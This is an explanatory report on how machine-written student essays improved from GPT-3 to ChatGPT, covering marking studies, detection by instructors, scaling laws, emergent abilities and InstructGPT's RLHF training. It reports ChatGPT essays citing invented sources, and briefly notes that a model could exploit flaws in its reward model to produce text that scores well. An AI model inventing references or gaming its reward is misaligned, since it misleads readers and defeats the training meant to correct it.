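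The difference was not statistically significant, and with only nine students in each group it was unlikely to be. The means and spreads that Bašić and colleagues report are compatible with effects from a loss of about one grade to a gain of about a third of a grade. None of the students had used ChatGPT before, and the model had learned mostly from English text. Bašić and colleagues also pointed to Fyfe's students, who had found it harder to write with GPT-2 than by themselves and had trouble fitting its text to their own style. A student who combines their own draft with a machine's has to edit the two together, unlike someone who hands in the machine's essay.

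By spring 2023, some English teachers suspected that essays with few mistakes were written by AI. In *ArguGPT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed 43 instructors and teaching assistants in China ten essays at a time, half by learners of English and half by OpenAI models, and asked them to identify the machine-written ones. The instructors recognised 66% of the essays by text-davinci-003 and 63% of those by gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT for developers, but only 37% of those by GPT-2. This reversed the result of tests on GPT-3's news articles three years earlier, in which better models had been harder to detect. The instructors took spelling mistakes and personal stories as signs of a human writer, and they often attributed GPT-2's weak essays to weak students. They praised the machine essays for their fluency and complete structure, but found the opinions general and the examples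 merely listed.

Invented sources were the most serious fault. Marketplace's *What happened when an entire class of college students had ChatGPT write* (2023) describes an assignment from Chris Howell, who taught religious studies at Elon University in North Carolina. Each student had ChatGPT write an essay, then graded it as if they were the professor. All 63 essays contained made-up information. One student found a real title credited to the wrong author and an article that apparently did not exist. That student gave the essay a failing grade, and a classmate gave a D.

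The two grades are probably harsher than a teacher's would have been, because the students knew who had written the essays and had to leave at least five comments. The inventions are harder to dismiss, although Howell noted that everyone had used the same prompt, so the 63 essays were not independent tests. The high-school essay of spring 2022 lost points because it had no sources, but by the following year ChatGPT was supplying false ones that a marker could detect only by looking them up.

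*Emerging trends* (Church, 2024) describes a homework assignment that Church set for his natural language processing class at Northeastern University in autumn 2023. Students wrote several short essays using chatbots and web search. Church had expected sports metaphors such as "drop the ball" to be hard for ChatGPT, but it explained them well. He rated it "amazingly good" on metaphors and software documentation, and "amazingly bad" on references and quotations. Most students didn't look up the references, and several cited the same survey article on search algorithms, which did not exist. The link led to a paper on another subject. These were master's students in the relevant field, and they had just discussed made-up references in class.

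Church's class met a year after ChatGPT's release, so the improvements of 2022 did not include the ability to cite sources reliably. The marks in Durham are consistent with this, because a 300-word exam answer leaves little room for references. A research paper with a bibliography was much harder for ChatGPT, and a careful marker would have had good reason to fail many of its attempts.

### How large the gain was

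The difference between the B-minus of 2021 and the first-class mark of 2022 is not a reliable measure of how much the models improved, because the essays differed in subject, length, country and grading scale. EduRef's editor also chose between attempts, while Yeadon and colleagues mostly did not. None of these experiments had teachers mark essays by GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT on the same questions.

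The effect of choosing between attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a model produces a usable essay on a fraction p of its attempts, and that the user can recognise one. The chance of getting at least one usable essay in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Larson's account suggests that p was about one half for GPT-3, although he made only a handful of attempts. At least one of two attempts would then succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. A model with p = 0.97 would do as well on its first attempt. If a teacher sees only the chosen essay, the two models can look equally good, even though GPT-3 needs a user who is willing to try five times and can tell which attempt to keep.

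Liu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. They had seven OpenAI models write argumentative essays, with most of the models answering the same questions from a language exam (TOEFL) and from writing exercises at Chinese universities. Software scored the essays, not teachers, but Liu and colleagues also counted the essays they had to discard. These were essays with fewer than 100 words, essays in which at least 40% of the sentences largely repeated one another, and essays that overlapped to the same extent with another essay by the same model. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

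| Model | Essays generated | Discarded for any reason | Discarded as repetitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-001 | 632 | 22% | 6.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 621 | 20% | 9.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1,130 | 4% | 2.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1,122 | 3% | 0.4% |

Text-davinci-002 barely improved on text-davinci-001, despite its new base model. The big improvement came with text-davinci-003, after RLHF. The later tuning therefore seems to have mattered more than the new base model for this type of failure. This is compatible with what Ye and colleagues found on short language exercises, because an essay can be full of errors without being repetitive.

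The comparison has some flaws. Liu and colleagues gave the GRE essay questions only to the last two models, which they considered more powerful. Answers to these questions made up about half of those models' essays, with one essay per question, so overlap was less likely. But even if all of text-davinci-003's discarded essays came from the other half, they would make up only about 7% of that half, still far below 20%. Overlap between essays also matters more to someone compiling a collection than to a student who needs a single essay. Repetition within an essay, which a teacher would notice, fell as well.

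GPT-2 was the only base model among the seven, which did not include the base version of GPT-3. Liu and colleagues had to give GPT-2 the opening sentences of human essays to continue, then delete those sentences from the results. They kept just 563 of its 4,573 essays, even after lowering the minimum length to 50 words. With the other models, an ordinary request was enough, and its wording made little difference. In a pilot test, they asked for an essay in five ways, one of which told the model to act as a professional writer with the potential to win a Nobel prize. The average scores differed by little more than a point, and the plainest request did as well as any.

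The marks and discard rates suggest that the best essay a patient user could get improved moderately, while the essay anyone could expect from a single request improved much more. In early 2021, a person who tried twice and tidied up the result could get a B-minus. By January 2023, pasting in a question was enough to match the students in nine of 32 courses. The evidence for the moderate gain is weaker because it depends on comparing marks from unrelated experiments. The larger gain is also supported by a comparison of several models on the same questions.

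### Grades after three years of ChatGPT

Later studies have looked at whole universities' grades instead of essays written for an experiment. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades from a large, selective public university in Texas. They cover 319 courses in every autumn semester from 2018 to 2025. For each course he used the syllabus published in August 2022, before ChatGPT, to work out what share of the required tasks consisted of writing or coding. He then compared how grades changed in courses with more and fewer such tasks:

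Y(c,t) = α(c) + λ(t) + β × Post(t) × Exposure(c) + ε(c,t)

Y is the share of students in course c who got an A in year t. α is the course's usual share of As, λ is the change in that year common to all courses, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Post is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. Exposure is the share of the course's tasks that involve writing or coding, from 0 to 1, and β measures how much more the share of As rose in exposed courses.

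Chirikov's estimate of β is 0.13, which he describes as a rise of 13 percentage points in the share of As. This is the estimated difference between a course with no writing or coding and a course consisting entirely of them. The average course had an exposure of 0.24, which corresponds to about 3 points. The average share of As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Coding made up about 1% of tasks in the average course, so the result mostly reflects writing.

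To test whether the rise meant that students were learning more with AI's help, Chirikov separated courses by how much of the grade came from homework. Exposure to AI had no detectable effect on the share of As where homework counted for little, but the estimated effect was 16 points larger where homework counted for more. Students who had learned more should also have done better in supervised exams, so he concluded that AI was doing some of the work for them. As a check, he repeated the analysis with oral presentations, for which AI is less useful, and found no effect.

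The extra As came mainly from students who would otherwise have got an A-minus or a B-plus, and the lowest grades changed little. If Chirikov is right that AI caused the increase, it was helping students meet a higher standard than a bare pass. He also summarises a similar study by Hausman and colleagues (2025), which found that grades at an Israeli university were higher and closer together in courses assessed at home. Chirikov cautions that the return to classroom teaching after the pandemic coincided with ChatGPT's release and may have affected the two types of course differently.

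Neither result shows when the models became good enough. Chirikov doesn't observe which students used AI or which model they chose, and his data after the release cover three years in which the models kept improving. The students also had that time to learn how to use them, unlike the nine beginners in Split.

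## Scaling laws and the dispute over sudden abilities

Teachers' marks show that machine-written essays improved, but not why. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI pretrained GPT-3.5 on a larger scale than GPT-3, or used its computing power more efficiently. The first argument for this is that by 2020 researchers could forecast a large model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from the losses of small models.

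### How loss depends on size and text

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth curves, and they fitted formulas to these, now known as scaling laws. When text was plentiful, the law for model size was

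L = (K / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode words and their positions) and K is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten doublings, which make a model about a thousand times larger, cut the loss by about 41%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for computation. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

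A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train a smaller one on more text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger but give it only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers likewise increased size much more than text. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG differ as much as threefold in size, but all three learned from about 300 billion tokens.

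Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. A model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

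"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives two reasons why its results differ from those of the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. Most of the models in the 2020 study were very small. Kaplan and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on the same schedule in every run. A model performs best once this rate has come down, so its loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there.

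To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

### The formula worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula for the loss:

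L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word. A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

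For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.06 and the text penalty is 0.25, which gives a loss of 2.00. GPT-3's shortage of text therefore raised its loss about four times as much as its limited size did. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss is 1.94.

The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded β too heavily, from 0.2849 to 0.28, and that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself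 used only 20, and the new fit gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that the original paper's very narrow confidence interval would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the fit with more precise readings of the chart. It finds an interval more than forty times wider than the published one, but supports the advice to increase model size and training text equally.

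| Model and constants | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, published constants | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, published constants | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| GPT-3, refitted constants | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla, refitted constants | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The table's calculations use unrounded penalties, with E = 1.69 for the published constants and about 1.82 for the refitted ones. The two fits predict almost the same loss for GPT-3, but the refit roughly halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage. Both fits are based on models trained on DeepMind's text, so 2.00 is an estimate for a model of GPT-3's dimensions, not the loss OpenAI measured. Chinchilla also used nearly twice as much computation as GPT-3, so only its comparison with Gopher tests the balance between model size and amount of training text.

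Small differences in loss can come with large differences in particular skills. The difference here is a few hundredths, which even with the published constants only lowers the perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.9. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than ten percentage points on exam questions about a written passage. It beat Gopher by only about three points at predicting a passage's last word, and it did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

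### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had drawn attention to this problem in February 2022, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Five of them had co-written the 2020 scaling paper. The paper compared the loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it, so performance on that task can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly.

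One example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the full model 80%. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, while the full model reached 60%. A Google model's success rate at writing short programs barely rose over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% when its size next doubled.

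Ganguli and colleagues also warned that developers might not know what a model could do until somebody typed the right input. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly when someone finds out how to ask for it.

That summer, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such jumps a name and a definition. An emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller ones. Percy Liang of Stanford was one of the sixteen authors. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

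| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on questions about common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
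| Benefiting from instruction tuning | FLAN | 68 billion |
| Beating chance at judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the last of these tests when given one example, and in 2020 Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded with broadly the same design at a much larger scale.

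The size at which an ability appears can differ between models. Wei and colleagues pointed to 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA did not. They suggested that one reason might be PaLM's training text, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work on an 11-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues don't list essay writing as an emergent ability, but if writing a passable essay was one, GPT-3.5 could have gained it from better text without being larger than GPT-3.

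### The objection about scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in May 2023 with a paper whose title asked whether emergent abilities were a mirage. Their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), attributes the jumps to the "choice of metric" rather than to "fundamental changes in model behavior". They argued that a model may improve steadily while an all-or-nothing score hides the improvement until it is nearly complete.

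Suppose that an answer is 50 tokens long and a marker gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

P = p⁵⁰

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all 50 are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 61% |
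| 99.9% | 0.001 | 95% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 90% has roughly halved its loss, but its score barely changes on a test that requires all 50 tokens of an answer to be correct. When its accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, its score on that test rises from 0.5% to 61%. If the test gave credit for each correct token instead, the same model would score 80%, then 90%, then 99%.

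The same reasoning makes GPT-3's addition look less sudden. If each sum has a three-digit answer that counts only when all three digits are right, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. This is a rough model because many of the answers have four digits and GPT-3's tokens don't match single digits. But on these figures the ability grew fairly steadily with each multiplication of the model's size, and the model that scored 1% already had some skill.

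Wei and colleagues had considered this objection a year earlier. For six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They still thought that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't need to get a long string of tokens right.

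*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model places on the wrong options. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one, if the probability of that wrong answer has risen even more. The loss on the correct answers can't reveal this, because it only measures the probability of the right answer.

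### Thresholds in the loss itself

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tried to settle the matter by training more than thirty models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve sets of questions, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and professional exams. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on a lot of text could match a larger one trained on less.

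On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. These included TriviaQA, which requires an exact answer, so strict scoring does not always produce a jump. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and two versions of a set of mathematics problems), the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question can do no better on this measure than to give each option 25%, for a score of

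(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On both measures, real improvement began at about the same loss as it did for ordinary accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did fall before the loss reached 2.2, which might look like gradual learning, but it was no better than 0.75 until then.

This is good evidence that some thresholds are more than an effect of scoring. But Du and colleagues used continuous measures on only two of the twelve sets, both made up of exam questions. They also found that scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below the threshold. Their threshold of 2.2 cannot be compared with the losses calculated above for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, because a model's loss depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens.

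More recent work has mostly suggested that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range. It also notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors had accepted that some jumps might be real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reaches the same mixed conclusion because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during a single training run. However, a change inside a small model during training does little to explain the difference between two commercial products.

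Some researchers think the apparent jumps come mainly from elicitation, or how well people draw out what a model can do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". In-context learning means picking up a task from the examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 did. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) summarises a similar argument, that larger models get steadily better at using examples and instruction tuning then makes them better at following requests. On this view, there may have been no single size at which models became able to write essays, because the number of ways to get an essay out of them kept growing.

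### Where essay marks fit in

An essay mark behaves mostly like a continuous measure. A marker doesn't fail an essay over one badly chosen word, and the markers in Durham could give any mark out of 100. If models improve smoothly, such marks should rise smoothly too. A coarse scale, like the one used for the GRE writing test, can still hide changes.

Some faults, however, can ruin an essay that is otherwise fine. A model may get stuck repeating a sentence, wander off the question or invent its main source. Suppose an essay has 600 tokens, any of which may begin a fault serious enough to fail it. If one token in 200 does so on average, only 5% of essays will have no such fault. That share rises to 55% at one token in 1,000, and to 94% at one in 10,000. As in Liang's example of gibberish tokens, the average loss would barely change, but a student would notice the difference at once. Students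 also either hand in a machine's essay or don't, so a fairly small gain in reliability could lead many of them to start at about the same time.

The drop in discard rates that Liu and colleagues recorded fits this description, but it came with the further tuning of text-davinci-003, not more pretraining. Scale is a more plausible explanation for the earlier step from GPT-3 to the GPT-3.5 base model, but the discard rate barely changed at that step.

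### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best public demonstration of scaling laws in a commercial model concerns GPT-4. Shortly after its training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The company fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computation used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and a and b are fitted constants. The loss was for a collection of OpenAI's own code, which GPT-4 had not seen in training. The final result lay almost exactly on the curve.

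OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, which it tested on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the one it shows in a chart, was very accurate. The predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

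OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself, which probably helped. In the 50-token example, the logarithm of the success rate is 50 × log p, so it rises with the accuracy per token and has no sudden jump. The method also needs smaller models that solve a problem at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero gives no trend to extend.

The results therefore don't contradict Ganguli and colleagues, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI reported no advance predictions for GPT-4's exam results or the quality of its essays. It published the forecasts it did make together with the results, and outsiders can't repeat the forecasting because OpenAI didn't release the computation figures.

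### The missing figures for GPT-3.5

Outsiders cannot use the formula to calculate GPT-3.5's loss, because it requires the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and OpenAI has published neither. If GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, the refitted formula gives the same loss as for GPT-3, 2.01. With the same number of parameters and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.95, which is lower than Chinchilla's own loss. A model with only 20 billion parameters would match GPT-3's loss if it were trained on 2 trillion tokens.

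Other developers' choices don't narrow the range much. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper came out in the same month as code-davinci-002, too late to have guided its training, though OpenAI may have reached similar conclusions on its own. Later developers went well past 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. The formula also assumes that the kind of text stays the same, but GPT-3.5's training data was newer than GPT-3's and included far more code. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best ratio of training text to model size depends on data quality.

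Test scores offer some indirect evidence. On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, slightly above Chinchilla. OpenAI found that human feedback made no difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, most of its 26-point gain came from pretraining. That would support the scale explanation in its broad sense, but it would not show whether GPT-3.5 was larger than GPT-3. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, and a model could get much better at picking the right answer from four without getting much better at planning an essay or keeping to the question.

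## What experiments on instruction tuning and human feedback showed

The drop in unusable essays came with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. OpenAI published much more about this kind of tuning than about GPT-3.5's pretraining, so outsiders can follow the tuning step by step.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a three-stage process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some they made up themselves. GPT-3 then learned to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining.

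In the second stage, the contractors ranked outputs instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs by quality, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Almost 46% of the customers' prompts in this set asked for open-ended writing, a category that includes essays.

OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number as a score. Training made the following loss as small as possible:

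loss = −(1 / C(K,2)) × E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the output the contractor preferred, y_l is the other output in the pair, and r is the score. K is the number of outputs in the ranking, and C(K,2) is the number of pairs among them. E is the average over the data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first output.

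| Score of preferred output minus score of the other | Predicted chance of that preference | Loss for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

A reward model gets a much larger penalty for confidently predicting the wrong winner than for giving both responses even odds. The reward model predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings weren't used to train it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

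In the third stage, the model that had learned from the written answers practised on about 31,000 customer prompts without any human answers. It wrote an output, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The algorithm tried to maximise

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

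π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to output y after prompt x. π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to the same output at the start of this stage. The term with β is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. If an output becomes a thousand times more probable than it was, for example, the penalty for it is 6.9β. Without such a penalty, the model could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model and produce odd text that happens to score well. In the last term, z is a passage from the pretraining text, and γ sets how much the model must keep up its skill at predicting such passages. OpenAI added this term because the tuned models had become worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss it called an "alignment tax".

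Without the last term, the problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal tuned model therefore multiplies the starting model's probability for each possible output by a factor that grows with the output's score. An essay that the starting model would write once in a million attempts can become typical if its score is high enough. In practice, the algorithm learns only from outputs the model produces, so that essay may never appear in training.

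### What the contractors preferred

OpenAI's contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, partly because GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before every prompt so that GPT-3 would treat the prompt as an instruction. When GPT-3 was given the best text they found, contractors preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons. Under the formula the reward model uses to relate preferences to scores, 85% corresponds to a score difference of 1.7 and 71% to a difference of 0.9. The added text therefore closed about half the gap, if preferences behave as the formula assumes.

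Contractors also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback did more to make a model helpful to OpenAI's customers than making it a hundred times larger. Tuning also took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. The training on written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning version took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure.

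Being helpful to OpenAI's customers did not mean that a small tuned model had gained the abilities of a large one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT at four sizes on removing offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3, % correct | InstructGPT, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
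| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Size mattered much more than tuning on this task, where tuning made almost no difference. A contractor could prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter model's output because it answered the right question in the right form, yet the same model failed nearly every time at an edit that the largest models managed in more than a third of cases. This is only one narrow task, but it is a reason not to treat the preference rates as a measure of general ability.

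Instruction tuning predates 2022. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing language datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. They then tested the tuned model, FLAN, on types of task left out of the tuning. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt. The gain depended on the number of datasets, the size of the model and whether the instructions were in ordinary language.

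*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported similar success with T0, a much smaller model. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), T0 outperformed models up to 16 times its size on many standard datasets. By late 2021, researchers outside OpenAI knew that tuning a model on some tasks could teach it to follow instructions for others.

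The FLAN and T0 datasets consist mostly of tasks with short answers that software can check. OpenAI tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each dataset, using about a million examples. Its contractors rated these models about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and lower than a model trained on only about 13,000 written demonstrations. The full InstructGPT won 78% of its comparisons with the FLAN version and 79% with the T0 version. OpenAI reported that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For essays, the kind of training example seems to have mattered more than the number.

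### What a preference rate leaves out

OpenAI asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 rambled about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote a neat paragraph, which opened with the caveat that there was no clear answer. It then gave the theories of "some experts", such as that a sock helps the brain to come out of its altered state, and ended with the caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The paragraph was structured like a competent school essay, but it accepted the question's absurd premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged so heavily because they had told contractors to reward humility.

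Truthfulness improved on OpenAI's tests. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Contractors still preferred its outputs to those of the full GPT-3, so training can make people prefer a model's outputs without making them more truthful.

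The 21% figure is also weak evidence about essays. A student who asks for an essay on Hume usually supplies no text for the model to stay within, and the summary test would not have caught an invented book. The contractors were not in a good position to catch one either, because OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, and usually had only one person judge each comparison. They were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but they put truth and the avoidance of harm first in the final evaluation. Training on such ratings rewards clear writing and answering the question asked much more than it rewards accurate references. The essays that teachers marked in 2023 were clear and on topic, but their references were unreliable.

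### Which models had which training

The results in the InstructGPT paper are for models that went through all three stages of training. OpenAI tuned the versions it sold for most of 2022, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, only on demonstrations and top-rated outputs, a simpler method it called FeedME. A model tuned this way learns from good examples but never has its own attempts scored during training.

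The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's tendency to fall back on the same few outputs. Its author had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed out the mistake. A commenter on the post relays Jan Leike's answer that the top-rated outputs used to train the model came from a mix of earlier models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any". OpenAI did not say whether any of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, but if some had, text-davinci-002 could have picked up some of its effects by imitating their outputs.

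OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF, to paying customers about ten months after announcing the InstructGPT results. The timing makes RLHF a good candidate to explain why text-davinci-003 produced far fewer unusable essays than text-davinci-002. However, OpenAI has not published the data behind either model, and the two models may differ in other ways.

In December 2022, Fu and colleagues wrote the best-known account of how these models were related. It combines OpenAI's documentation with a good deal of inference, and another site reposted it as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023).

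| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI tuned code-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-002 | Documentation |
| Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had RLHF | Documentation and OpenAI's announcements |
| Code-davinci-002 did not start from the GPT-3 of 2020 | Inference from its newer training data and its capacity for longer texts |
| Training on code gave the models step-by-step reasoning | Inference from which models could do it |
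| Tuning unlocked abilities that the base model already had | Inference from the small amount of tuning data |
| RLHF made answers longer and more balanced | Informal experience of users |

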